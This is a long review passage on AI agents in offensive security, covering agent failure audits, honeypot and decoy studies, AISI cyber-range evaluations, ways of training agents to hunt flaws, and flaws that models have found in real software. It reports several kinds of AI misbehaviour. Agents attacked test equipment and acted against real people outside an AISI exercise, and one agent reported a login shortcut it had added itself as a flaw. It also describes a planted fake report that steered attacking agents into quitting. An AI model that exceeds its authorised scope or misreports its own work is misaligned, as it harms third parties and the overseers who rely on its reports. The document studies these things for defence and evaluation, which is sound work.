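Tarun Koyalwar works for ProjectDiscovery, a company that makes security tools. In an audit he presented in Las Vegas in 2026, he ran Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four downloadable Chinese models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4) on 54 websites with planted flaws, without giving them source code or hints. He reports in *Watching Agents Work* that he then read every failure in the raw logs.

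There were 54 failures, coincidentally the same as the number of websites. The agent did not find the flaw in only one of these failures. In 46, it targeted the right flaw but could not complete the attack.

In most successes, the agent first looked at a page, named the flaw it expected, and tested for that flaw without surveying the rest of the site. These guesses were usually right, and they took less work and time than a systematic search. This is close to how Klein's firefighters worked and how Wilson's hackers described their own work.

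Differences in the tasks explain much of the apparent conflict between Koyalwar's results and the finding that agents mostly lose track of what to pursue. A small website with one planted flaw has few wrong places to look, and Deng and colleagues also found mostly capability gaps on short web challenges. Neither test required agents to choose among two hundred functions. A model might guess well on a small site because it recognises the standard types of exercise, but still have a poor sense of where to start on a large one.

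Some of the failures are strange by human standards. One agent named the flaw and the right technique three times in forty turns, but did something else each time. Another read the correct address in a settings file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one. A human beginner could make the second mistake once or twice, but would probably soon wonder why nothing was working.

Koyalwar cannot say how many of these agents lacked the skill to finish and how many had it but failed to use it on that run. His two methods of measuring this give estimates that differ by a factor of about five. He also had less evidence about Anthropic's models, because the company releases only a summary of their reasoning, which omits most of what he needed.

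Older systems failed in similar ways. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025), a Virginia Tech study, tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and three harnesses that divide the work among several modules. The agents issued malformed commands even after receiving error messages that identified the mistake, and they repeated steps they had already completed. None of them managed to intercept another machine's traffic, which requires reacting to events as they happen.

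When the agents failed to intercept traffic, they had tried standard ways of redirecting it without checking the machines' settings, which ruled those methods out. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the setup, in which the agents saw the network only through text descriptions and could not respond within a fraction of a second. A human tester with the same restrictions might also have failed to intercept anything, but she would have had time to check the settings.

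### Bait that models notice and attack anyway

Defenders sometimes plant decoys, such as a file of fake passwords, that legitimate users have no reason to open. Opening one sets off an alarm. To avoid setting off the alarm, an intruder has to read the target correctly and then drop an attractive lead, so decoys test both skills.

Snehal Antani, the head of the security company Horizon3, told Big Technology that expert human hackers take such bait 37% of the time and AI models 92%. Horizon3 sells decoys and sponsored the interview. Its own white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), puts the models' average at 78.5%. Only the four worst performers reached 92%: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

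In the white paper's experiment, the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton tested 21 models on 174 snapshots of what an intruder might see, such as file listings and web server replies. Each model marked the lines it would attack and the lines it classed as traps. The human figure comes from 47 people in an earlier study that used the same framework.

When a model's reasoning mentioned a trap, it still fell for the trap 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Models that mentioned traps more often were not noticeably better at avoiding them. Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for it 73% of the time, while Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick recognised one in 10% and fell for it 68% of the time.

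The experiment is weaker evidence about live attacks than the headline suggests. hrbrmstr (2026) notes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory. Marking a line opened no file and set off no alarm. The models marked far more of the real flaws than the humans did, 77.6% against 44%. If these percentages are comparable with those for the bait, the models marked real flaws and traps at almost the same rate, and the humans were only seven points better at telling them apart. On that reading, the main difference is that the models marked more of everything. This is a lack of caution that people might also show if they had nothing to lose by marking a line.

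The white paper's examples are also mixed. In the clearest one, a model calls a file named passwords.txt an obvious honeypot (a decoy meant to attract intruders) and marks it for attack. But in Opus 4.8's example, the model had concluded that nothing on the page looked like bait, so it missed the trap. Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two lines as suspicious and then attacked a third. Opus 4.7 reasoned that a very old version number could be a decoy or could mean the server had many known flaws, and judged it worth investigating, which is reasonable when there is no penalty for being caught.

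Even so, some models do seem to notice a cue and then ignore it. This is the reverse of tacit knowledge, because the model states what it knows but doesn't act on it. In Klein's account, recognising a situation brings to mind both its name and the usual response, but a model that writes "honeypot" and then attacks has produced only the name.

The remark may have little to do with the decision. Training text contains many warnings about files called passwords.txt, so a model can write such a warning in the right place without it affecting what the model does next. The lack of a penalty is another possible cause, but it can't explain all such cases. Koyalwar's agent named the right technique three times, and acting on it was the way to win.

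*Rouxii* (2026) compared agents that differed only in their prompts. It credits advice about deception with raising the rate at which they spotted decoys from 19% to 97%. So the models could use this knowledge when told it was relevant, a reminder that an experienced intruder would not normally need.

### Quitting on bad advice

An agent that avoids everything suspicious will also miss real targets. Tracebit, which sells decoys too, tested this on live agents in a cloud account. Its *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 runs of up to two hours each, using seven models. In one condition, the researchers planted a fake penetration test report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Before they added the report, four of the models (GPT-5.6 Cyber and versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) had reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs. With the report in place, they did so in 2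 of 40. Some agents treated the report as accurate and stopped early.

These agents readily dropped good leads because of instructions in a document, without finding out whether the document was right. Happe and Cito's testers, by contrast, said they checked their tools' results. A convincing forged report might also fool some human testers, but Tracebit did not test this.

The two companies' results are hard to reconcile, because a model's own suspicion had almost no effect in Horizon3's experiment, while a written warning had an enormous effect in Tracebit's. hrbrmstr points to an earlier Tracebit study in which telling agents that decoys might be present also sharply reduced their success. Agents may give more weight to a statement they read than to a suspicion they form themselves. But the difference could also come from the setting, since one experiment used a questionnaire and the other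 used tools in a live account.

Tracebit's strongest result for defenders came from using nine kinds of trap at once. For the six models with complete cost records, the average cost of each objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran for 81 minutes instead of 9, but still reached at least one objective in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Opus. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, and this deserves some weight because it goes against Tracebit's own interest.

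*Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a system that has decoys with an equally secure one that doesn't. Tracebit's comparison runs also contained ordinary decoys, so its figures measure the effect of adding more elaborate ones. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, who have no product to sell, offer some support in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. They report that they could lure and expose agents with decoys and trap them in loops, which means the agents failed to notice that their lead was going nowhere.

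### From 16 steps to a finished attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

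In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Persistence explains some of this. The models got further the more tokens they used, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expected them to improve beyond it. But Opus 4.6 completed fewer steps than Mythos Preview with the same limit, so persistence can't be the whole explanation. Mythos Preview may have chosen its leads better or just carried out each step better, and the average number of steps completed doesn't distinguish between the two.

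AISI cautions that the network was small and weakly defended, that nobody was watching it, and that the agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. An agent therefore had no reason to drop a lead for being too noisy. Like a CTF player, it also had encouragement to keep trying, because the designers had planted a route to the end.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the next test, which did not include that encouragement. The network had stronger security and no planted route. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.

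*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that a model can read an unfamiliar target. It reports that the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier networks. Votipka's reverse engineers worked in much the same way, as did Ines when she guessed the order of the program's checks. The agents Huang and colleagues tested the year before had not even checked the target's settings.

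The network was still easier than AISI intended. A mistake in its router let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automated software protected individual computers, but there was no security team to respond. The network also had no real users, cloud services or legacy equipment, so it contained less irrelevant detail than a real company's network.

Deng and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove the complexity barriers. The AISI results count against this, since newer models now complete long attacks that older ones could not. But the results don't refute it, because a model can complete an attack and still waste a lot of effort. AISI also thinks a better harness could improve the results further.

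### What persistence costs

When an attacker can easily start again after a failure and nobody is watching, persistence replaces some of the skill of knowing when to drop a lead. A model that finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts has about a 66% chance of finishing at least once in three tries, if the tries are independent. At 6 of 10, the chance is about 94%.

The price of an AI-run attack has fallen quickly. In April 2026, the blogger Bowley (2026) calculated in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would do the 32-step attack more cheaply, faster and more reliably than Mythos Preview. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder network cost $168, according to Help Net Security. AISI estimated that the easier network would take a human 20 hours. If the harder one would take at least as long, a human would have to work for $8.40 an hour or less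 to match GPT-6.2 Astra's price.

Cost and run time may now reveal more about agents than scores do. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra could have been faster because it dropped bad leads sooner, wrote better exploits or ran on faster computers, and only the logs could show which.

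Deng and colleagues' figures suggest that knowing when to drop a lead still makes an agent more efficient. On the company network, PentestGPT v2 made 18% more calls to the model than the older harnesses but compromised more than twice as many machines, or about 1.7 times as many per call.

Noise is harder to make up for with more attempts, because each attempt adds to the risk of discovery. Tracebit reports that in 95.9% of 951 attack runs, decoys warned the defender before the agent's first critical action, typically eight minutes before. However, Tracebit is a vendor and chose the test conditions, and the warning helps only if somebody responds in time. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, says that the December results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The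 tests included no such team, so they can't show whether a model could evade one.

An agent that keeps trying may also attack systems it doesn't have permission to attack. Koyalwar saw agents attack the test equipment, most often when the challenge had no solution. They seemed to treat the equipment as part of the challenge. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that agents in its own tests acted against real people outside the exercise in July 2026. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Being stuck may not have caused all of these actions, and AISI had given the agents internet access.

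Any of these actions would break the rules of engagement in a paid penetration test. Ines spent her last two days on functions where she found nothing, then stopped and wrote her report. An agent that did the same would get no credit in an exercise it can pass only by capturing a flag.

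## Training experiments with advisories, trajectories and feedback

Agents are often bad at deciding which leads to pursue and when to drop them, so researchers have tried to train them to do better. The training data ranges from public security advisories to records of experts at work, and each kind leaves out a different part of what experts know.

### A playbook built from 813 advisories

An advisory is a public notice that describes a known flaw and the software versions it affects. Like Ines's report, it gives the result of a search but leaves out the steps. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat such searches and learn from their mistakes. Their system, EvoHunt, improves only a playbook, which starts empty, and leaves the model and the harness unchanged.

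The agents learned from 813 advisories about serious flaws in open-source software, published between January 2023 and December 2025. The test used a held-out set of 371 more, published in the first four months of 2026.

For each advisory, an audit agent receives the current playbook and the vulnerable program's source code, but not the advisory itself. It can also run the program, and it has 20 turns and at most two hours to report and demonstrate flaws. An evaluator, also a language model, then compares the report with the advisory and writes up what went wrong. A third agent, the reviser, edits the playbook in response. Its edits should be general lessons that don't name particular programs.

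Suppose an advisory concerns a printable summary that skips a permission check, like the one Ines found. The audit agent tests the main page, sees that the check works there and moves on. The evaluator notes that the agent never opened the summary. The reviser might then add a rule that when an agent finds a check in one place, it should look for the same check everywhere else the data appears.

EvoHunt tests the old and new versions of the playbook on the same batch of up to ten new cases and a few earlier ones, and keeps whichever scores higher. Finding the right flaw counts for 70% of the score and demonstrating it for 30%. Wang and colleagues ran the process once with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and once with GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, at a total cost of about $1,400. Each playbook went through 38 accepted revisions.

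In the final test, an agent got credit only if it identified the same component and the same underlying mistake as the advisory. The researchers also gave the finished playbooks to two smaller Qwen models, each with a short supplement on how to follow them.

| Model | Playbook | Target flaws found (of 371) | Found with a full working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 23 | 23 |
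| GLM-5.1 | None | 36 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own | 42 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4's | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.1's | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4's | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-5.1's | 17 | 7 |

GPT-5.4 found almost four times as many of the target flaws with its playbook as without it, a difference too large to be luck. GLM-5.1's six extra flaws could easily be luck, but its rise from 18 to 31 working exploits is more convincing. Even the best agent missed nearly nine in ten of the targets, though it got no credit for any other real flaws it may have found in the same programs.

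Memory of the advisories is unlikely to explain the gains. GLM-5.1's training text extends into January 2026, so the model may have read some of the test advisories, but it would have had the same advantage without the playbook. The design is weaker because the comparison agents had no guidance, and a page of ordinary advice from an experienced tester might have produced part of the gain.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the process taught agents how to judge their findings as well as where to look. With the playbook, the share of GPT-5.4's findings that the judge accepted as serious rose from 10.7% to 27.1%. Human reviewers checked samples of the accepted findings that matched no advisory. They rejected 29% of those GPT-5.4 made without a playbook and none of the 25 it made with one, though a sample of 25 can't rule out an error rate of one in ten. GLM-5.1's playbook brought no such improvement,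 and reviewers rejected about 45% of its sampled findings both with and without it. The judge was GPT-5.4, so it may have favoured reports written in its own style.

### The intuitions the playbooks contain

Because the playbooks are text, anyone can read what the agents learned. GPT-5.4's playbook has 1,616 lines. Its instructions are to start where outside input enters a program, keep three to six suspicious components under consideration, and compare a suspected flaw with similar code nearby before settling on it. Its 19 guides to particular bug classes include what to look for, how to confirm a flaw, and common false positives.

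GLM-5.1's playbook is longer, at 2,177 lines, and more insistent, with more than thirty instructions to list everything or continue auditing. After each finding, the agent must complete a checklist meant to stop it from fixating on that finding. Happe and Cito had warned of the same habit in human testers, who find flaws where they concentrate and miss them elsewhere. Much of this is relational knowledge in Collins's sense.

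The two playbooks were developed from the same advisories but contain opposite advice on dropping leads. The advice in GPT-5.4's playbook is to prune the list of suspects, while the advice in GLM-5.1's is to keep going. The best rule may depend on the model following it. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the researchers ran each process only once and each playbook kept the layout of its first accepted revision.

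The smaller models' results favour the first explanation. Both did better with GLM-5.1's exhaustive playbook than with GPT-5.4's, and Wang and colleagues think this is because GPT-5.4's leaves the reader to decide which components to keep and when to stop. GPT-5.4 wrote down a rule to drop the weaker leads but not the judgment needed to recognise them, so the rule helps only a reader who already has that judgment.

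Written heuristics can also narrow a search too far. In roughly 2–7% of cases, an agent found the target flaw without a playbook but missed it with one. Wang and colleagues suspect the playbook directed attention away from simpler bugs that a less disciplined agent would have come across.

*SelfOp* (2026) uses a security agent's scored runs to improve its written instructions. In one example, an agent had to produce an input that triggered a flaw in curl, a program for transferring data. It submitted what was in effect a copy of one of curl's own test files, which had the right format but did not show that the flaw was reachable. The analysis traced this failure to a missing warning in the instructions and proposed adding one. Experts would be unlikely to think of such a warning because few of them would make the mistake.

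Guidance can also focus on one project. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, describes a tool called Security Context that turns a program's past flaws and fixes into a guide to where similar mistakes may remain. PentesterLab thinks such a guide may be more valuable than another generic checklist, but cites no test of this.

Joseph Thacker and a colleague built a bug-hunting agent over five months and, according to PentesterLab, improved it by repeatedly noticing where it behaved unlike a real hacker. It tended to accept the first plausible explanation and move on, and more instructions did not fix this. They had to add loops that forced it to keep investigating weak signals, and a separate component that decided which targets deserved more time. Another agent, whose only job was to disprove findings, lowered the share of false reports from about 80% to 60%. EvoHunt's written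 rules may have worked better than these instructions because EvoHunt kept only versions that raised the score. Practitioners disagree about whether such knowledge belongs in the harness or the model.

### Published exploits and a small model

In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues at Cisco (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small downloadable model, to imitate exploits for more than 4,500 publicly catalogued flaws. Many of the original exploits were incomplete or badly explained, so a larger model first rewrote them and added step-by-step reasoning. The small model therefore learned from the larger model's account of how to arrive at each exploit, which may differ from how the original author did it.

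The researchers tested the result on 68 other flaws. GPT-5.2 compared each exploit with a published one and scored it out of 26. On 46 flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the average score rose from 6.58 to 9.38. On 22 path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, the average fell from 13.53 to 10.18.

Nobody ran the exploits, so a higher score does not show that more of them worked. About half of the improvement on remote code execution came from safer behaviour, documentation and tidier code. The score for accuracy in targeting the flaw's cause, the criterion closest to understanding the flaw, rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. The training seems to have improved how the model presents exploits more than its ability to find ones that work.

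Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal depends more on memorised patterns, and remote code execution more on reasoning through several steps. This could explain why the training helped more with remote code execution. It doesn't explain why the path traversal score fell, especially as the training data included 234 path traversal flaws. The untrained model was already much better at path traversal, so that score may have had further to fall when the model was trained to imitate another. With only 22 test cases, some of the drop may also be chance.

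### Trajectories and what becomes of the failures

*Cyber-Zero*, one of the two main trajectory projects of 2025, generated its trajectories without a running target. One model simulated the competitor and another simulated the terminal, both working from a published write-up. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) notes that the resulting trajectories include errors and troubleshooting.

However, both the mistakes and the terminal output are a model's guesses. An agent might learn from them how to recover from a typical error, but it probably could not learn anything about a target's behaviour that the simulating model had not already learned. *Cyber-Zero*'s trained models nevertheless did well on several sets of CTF challenges, narrowing the gap between open and proprietary models of the time. Their success may owe as much to the similarity between CTF challenges as to the realism of the simulation.

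Zhuo and colleagues used running challenges, so their agents received real responses. Their software prepared each challenge in half a second on average, while an expert could take an hour. They also found that the variety of models supplying the trajectories affected the result. Votipka thought varied experience set human experts apart, and something similar may be true of agents. The effect could also arise simply because models that make different mistakes supply more kinds of example.

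Finished write-ups can teach a model something even without this setup. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists Cipher, a 2024 model trained on 300 write-ups of practice machines, which matched a model ten times its size. Neither model was among the best at the time, so the comparison shows little about how much write-ups alone can improve a strong model.

Training on successful runs remains the standard method. *FailForge* (2026), which concerns ordinary programming rather than security, also makes some use of failed runs. When a teacher model fails a task on all five of its first attempts, the system analyzes the failures and writes a general procedure for avoiding them. The teacher then makes five more attempts with the procedure available, and the system adds the first success to the training data. For comparison, the researchers also gave the teacher five more attempts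 without help, and five with a hint based partly on the correct fix. The unaided attempts are a sensible control because a task may fail five times through bad luck.

The training data still excludes the failed runs, so the student model is trained on the better approach but not on the mistake that led to it.

*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on a family of security models, provides slight evidence that training can reduce futile persistence. In one test, the number of runs with more than ten submissions fell to two (1% of the total) for Feyospace-s0, and neither succeeded. The model may have become better at recognising hopeless attempts, or it may just have found the right answer sooner or given up more readily on everything.

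### What a checker can reward

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* argues for going beyond imitation. A model that copies a stronger teacher may pick up the teacher's style without its ability. It also sees only the situations the teacher encountered, so it has no example of how to recover from a mistake the teacher never made. The researchers therefore started with imitation and then had the model practise, with a main reward of +1 for gaining administrator rights and −1 for failing. Pentest-R1, described in *Staying on the Attack Path*, likewise learned from more than 500 penetration testing exercises before practising on live CTF challenges, where it could learn to correct its own errors.

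How much such a reward can teach depends on how it reaches individual decisions. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward counts relative to the others:

Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose an agent attacks a copy of the veterinary software eight times and succeeds twice. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In the simplest version, every step in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If the agent spent three hours on the search box in a successful attempt before turning to the transfer function, training makes that detour more likely. Training also makes a sound decision to drop the search box less likely if the agent later failed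 for some other reason.

Over thousands of attempts, these errors should partly cancel out. If agents that drop the search box early succeed more often, training will gradually favour dropping it. But this takes many attempts at tasks the model can sometimes do. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them, even if some of its choices were sensible.

The checker also has to be reliable. *MiMo-V2.6* rejected a language model as the judge because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs. CyberGym's checker avoids this problem by running each input on two versions of a program. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), an input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

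Business logic and stealth are harder to check. Somebody would have to write a separate test for each of the clinics' rules, and the practice system would need defenders who respond as real ones would in order to reward stealth.

*Mastermind* (2026) comes closer to training judgment separately from skill. It uses one model to choose a strategy and another to carry it out, and trains only the first, so improvements should come mainly from better strategies. It also rewards reaching intermediate milestones in CyberGym tasks, so a good plan can get some credit even if the attempt fails. However, the task again describes the flaw in advance, so the agent gets little practice in deciding where to look.

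Practice material can also run out, because researchers have to wait for people to discover and disclose flaws. *CyberForge* (2026) avoids this wait by planting flaws in whole software projects and verifying them. Planted flaws also let researchers reward an agent for looking in the right place, which is useful if the flaws are where real programmers would leave them.

### Explaining experts from their behaviour

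A model could also work out the rules experts follow from records of what they do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring for children in the first five years of school.

The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations, each ending with a pupil's mistake and two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model used these to write a list of steps that experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared this list with a three-step guide from earlier interviews with four expert tutors. Those interviews had used cognitive task analysis, as Wilson and Votipka did with hackers.

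In 122 new conversations, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale when it followed the guide it had drawn from experts' behaviour than when it followed the experts' own guide. The difference was larger in an experiment with 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. Without a guide, their replies scored 0.84 points below the experts'. The experts' guide reduced this gap to 0.43 points and the guide drawn from behaviour removed it, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the novices had become as good as experts.

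The title overstates these results. The model's guide outperformed the experts' own guide mainly in how caring the replies sounded, and the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant in either experiment. One step in the model's guide was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies written with it opened with something like "Good try". Expert tutors probably know that they encourage children and left it implicit in the interviews. If so, the model recovered something they could have put into words but had not thought to emphasise.

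Cho and colleagues also tried general teaching tips from two university websites, which did about as well overall as the model's guide but produced less useful replies. A guide the model wrote without seeing any real conversations was no better than the experts' own, and guides based on only one to three conversations gave unstable results. An older, weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did not benefit from the method.

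The result probably doesn't carry over to a whole penetration test. A tutor's choice depends largely on a few lines of conversation, and the reply shows its tone. Ines's choice of the transfer function depended partly on earlier jobs that a recording of her week wouldn't show, and nobody could tell whether it was good until the third day.

The method might suit smaller decisions, such as whether a crash deserves further work. Researchers could show experts and beginners the same few hundred crash reports, record which ones each group would pursue, and have a model explain the difference. They could then test the explanation on new crashes and confirm some of the answers by building exploits. That would be a firmer check than the tutoring study's scores, which came mainly from GPT-4o and agreed only moderately with experienced tutors' ratings of usefulness.

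### Steering a model towards calm

Hackers also describe a temperament of patience through failure and suspicion of apparent dead ends. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) tried to induce similar states in a small security model made by their own company, Alias Robotics.

The researchers got ideas for which emotions to try from practitioners' accounts and studies of hackers, but derived the emotions' internal representations from the model. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 360 short stories that conveyed the emotion without naming it. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted what all the emotions had in common. The result for each emotion was a direction, a pattern of activity that they could add in small amounts while the model worked. Adding the "calm" direction pushes the model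 towards whatever distinguished the calm stories from the rest, and does not require the model to feel anything.

They tested this on 171 guided subtasks from 40 CTF challenges, with up to five steps per subtask. The controls were the unsteered model and a placebo direction, "docile", which was unrelated to their theory of hackers. They ran each main condition ten times.

| Condition | Change in subtasks solved, in percentage points | 95% interval excludes zero? |
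|---|---|---|
| Calm | +2.1 | No |
| Desperate | +2.0 | No |
| Serene | +1.6 | No |
| Docile (placebo) | −0.7 | No |
| Self-confident | −1.1 | No |
| Vigilant | −1.2 | No |
| "Offensive hacker" blend, including pride, defiance and contempt | −2.7 | Yes |
| Switching between calm, serene and desperate | +4.2 | Yes |

Calm appeared to add 6.4 points in its first run but only 2.1 after ten runs, so a single run would have overstated the effect about threefold.

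The switching method is the only positive result that is statistically significant. Before each response, part of the model uses the recent context to select the desperate direction for cryptography, serene for reverse engineering and calm for most other work. The gain is about seven subtasks out of 171. But the researchers had chosen these pairings from earlier results on the same 40 challenges, so the test measures whether the gain repeats, not whether it carries over to new tasks. They also tried many conditions, which makes it more likely that one would look impressive by chance, and the gain over calm alone could still be due to chance. Switching among the three directions at random would have been a useful control.

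Reversing calm had a much larger effect, lowering the score by up to 11.2 points, or 71%. Composure may be important to the model's work, but a strong push in almost any direction could disrupt a network of this size. The placebo does little to separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't reverse it at the same strength and in the same layer.

There is also little sign that composure improved how the model handled dead ends. It repeated 11.7% of its failed commands word for word without steering, and between 11.5% and 15% with steering. The guided subtasks specified what to work on next, so the model had few chances to choose its own leads.

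## Vulnerabilities that models have found in real software

Searching ordinary software for unknown flaws is a better test of whether a model can tell where bugs are likely to be than most training exercises, in which somebody already knows what the flaw is. Since 2025, models have found hundreds of confirmed flaws this way, many in programs that people had been checking for years.

### A Linux flaw that needs two connections

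Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes a case from the year before his QuickJS experiment. While studying the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, he had found a flaw in its login code by hand, and he used this flaw to test OpenAI's o3 model. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, explained what the software does and who might attack it, and told it to look for places where the program uses memory after releasing it. He repeated the request 100 times and gave the model no tools.

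The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and made 28 false reports. These add up to 102, presumably because some runs produced more than one report. Happe and Cito describe the 8 successes as finding a previously unknown flaw, but Heelan had found it himself before the test.

The new flaw turned up when Heelan widened the search to about 12,000 lines of code, covering every command the server accepts. The model now found the login flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but while reading the other reports, Heelan found one that described the new flaw, a similar one in the code for logging off. He estimated the ratio of useful to useless output at about 1 to 50.

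To see the new flaw, a reader has to think about two connections at once. The file-sharing protocol lets two connections share one login session. When a user logs off on the first connection, the program waits for that connection's unfinished requests, then releases the memory that holds the user's details. It doesn't wait for the second connection, which may still be using that memory. The logoff code looks safe when read from top to bottom because the program erases its reference to the memory almost immediately, but the second connection might use the released memory in the brief interval before that.

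Heelan had proposed fixing the login flaw by erasing the reference in the same way. When he read o3's report, he realised this would not be enough. He had exploited shared sessions in an earlier flaw but hadn't thought of them this time. Some of o3's reports on the login flaw contained the same mistake, and others avoided it. Running the model several times can therefore turn up something an expert forgot, provided somebody notices which reports are better.

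The experiment provides less evidence about how well models choose where to look, because Heelan picked the component, the bug class and the code. His choices probably helped a good deal. Ten independent runs have about a 57% chance of finding a flaw at a success rate of 8% per run, but only about a 10% chance at 1%. One success in 100 runs is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the drop suggests that models of that period needed someone to narrow the search for them.

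### One request for every file

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a mechanical way to narrow the search in *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. A model first rates every file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting, and Carlini discards those rated 1 or 2. For each remaining file, he gives an agent the same short prompt, which asks it to find a flaw in the program and suggests looking at that file. The agent can follow the code into other files and may report that it found nothing.

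A separate agent then tries to reproduce each reported flaw on a clean copy of the program. This catches cases where an agent adds a shortcut to its own copy to get past the login, loses track of this as its context fills up, and later reports the shortcut as a flaw. Carlini reviews the most serious of the remaining reports by hand.

Carlini says that he would rely on intuition to choose among the files, but "the model doesn't need the intuition. It could just look everywhere." The model is so fast and cheap that he accepts that much of its work is wasted on uninteresting code, such as kernel drivers that the computer hasn't loaded.

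In March 2026, he also thought that he could still choose files slightly better than the model, and that he would beat it on a self-contained piece of 300 lines if both had the same time. By his account, then, the model's advantage was that it could cover more code. In this case, an agent matched an expert's results without having the expert's judgment.

The procedure still involves some choice. The rating step is a rough version of Ines's choice among two hundred functions, and any flaw in a discarded file is likely to be missed. Each agent must also decide what to read after its first file.

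A single pass can also miss bugs. In an earlier project, Carlini's team ran agents about 20 times from each starting point, and at some points only 2 of the 20 runs found a bug. If a run has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 20 independent runs will find it about 88% of the time. Carlini went over the interesting parts of the Linux kernel only 5 or 10 times, which would give a 41% or 65% chance of finding such a flaw. When the hosts asked whether he would feel confident about a program's security after one of these searches, he said no.

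Most of Anthropic's best-known total came from that earlier project, not the file-by-file procedure. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. The agents mostly started from the entry points of OSS-Fuzz, a service that continually sends malformed inputs to open-source programs, so people had already chosen where data would enter each program. But conventional fuzzers had been testing the same entry points for years, so the remaining flaws were ones that fuzzers don't easily find.

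The team concentrated on memory errors because software can detect them automatically. Anthropic's researchers, and later outside experts, validated the findings before reporting them. A message in Openwall (2026) links the fixes for the three flaws described in the announcement to public changes in the affected programs. This confirms those three flaws, but they are a small sample of the 500.

The file-by-file procedure has also worked where no automatic test was available. Carlini used it on Ghost, a widely used program for running websites that had no critical flaws on record. Opus 4.6 found one that let a stranger create an administrator account by interfering with a database query. Carlini's request had not mentioned this kind of flaw, but it is one of the best documented.

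### Firefox before and after a stronger model

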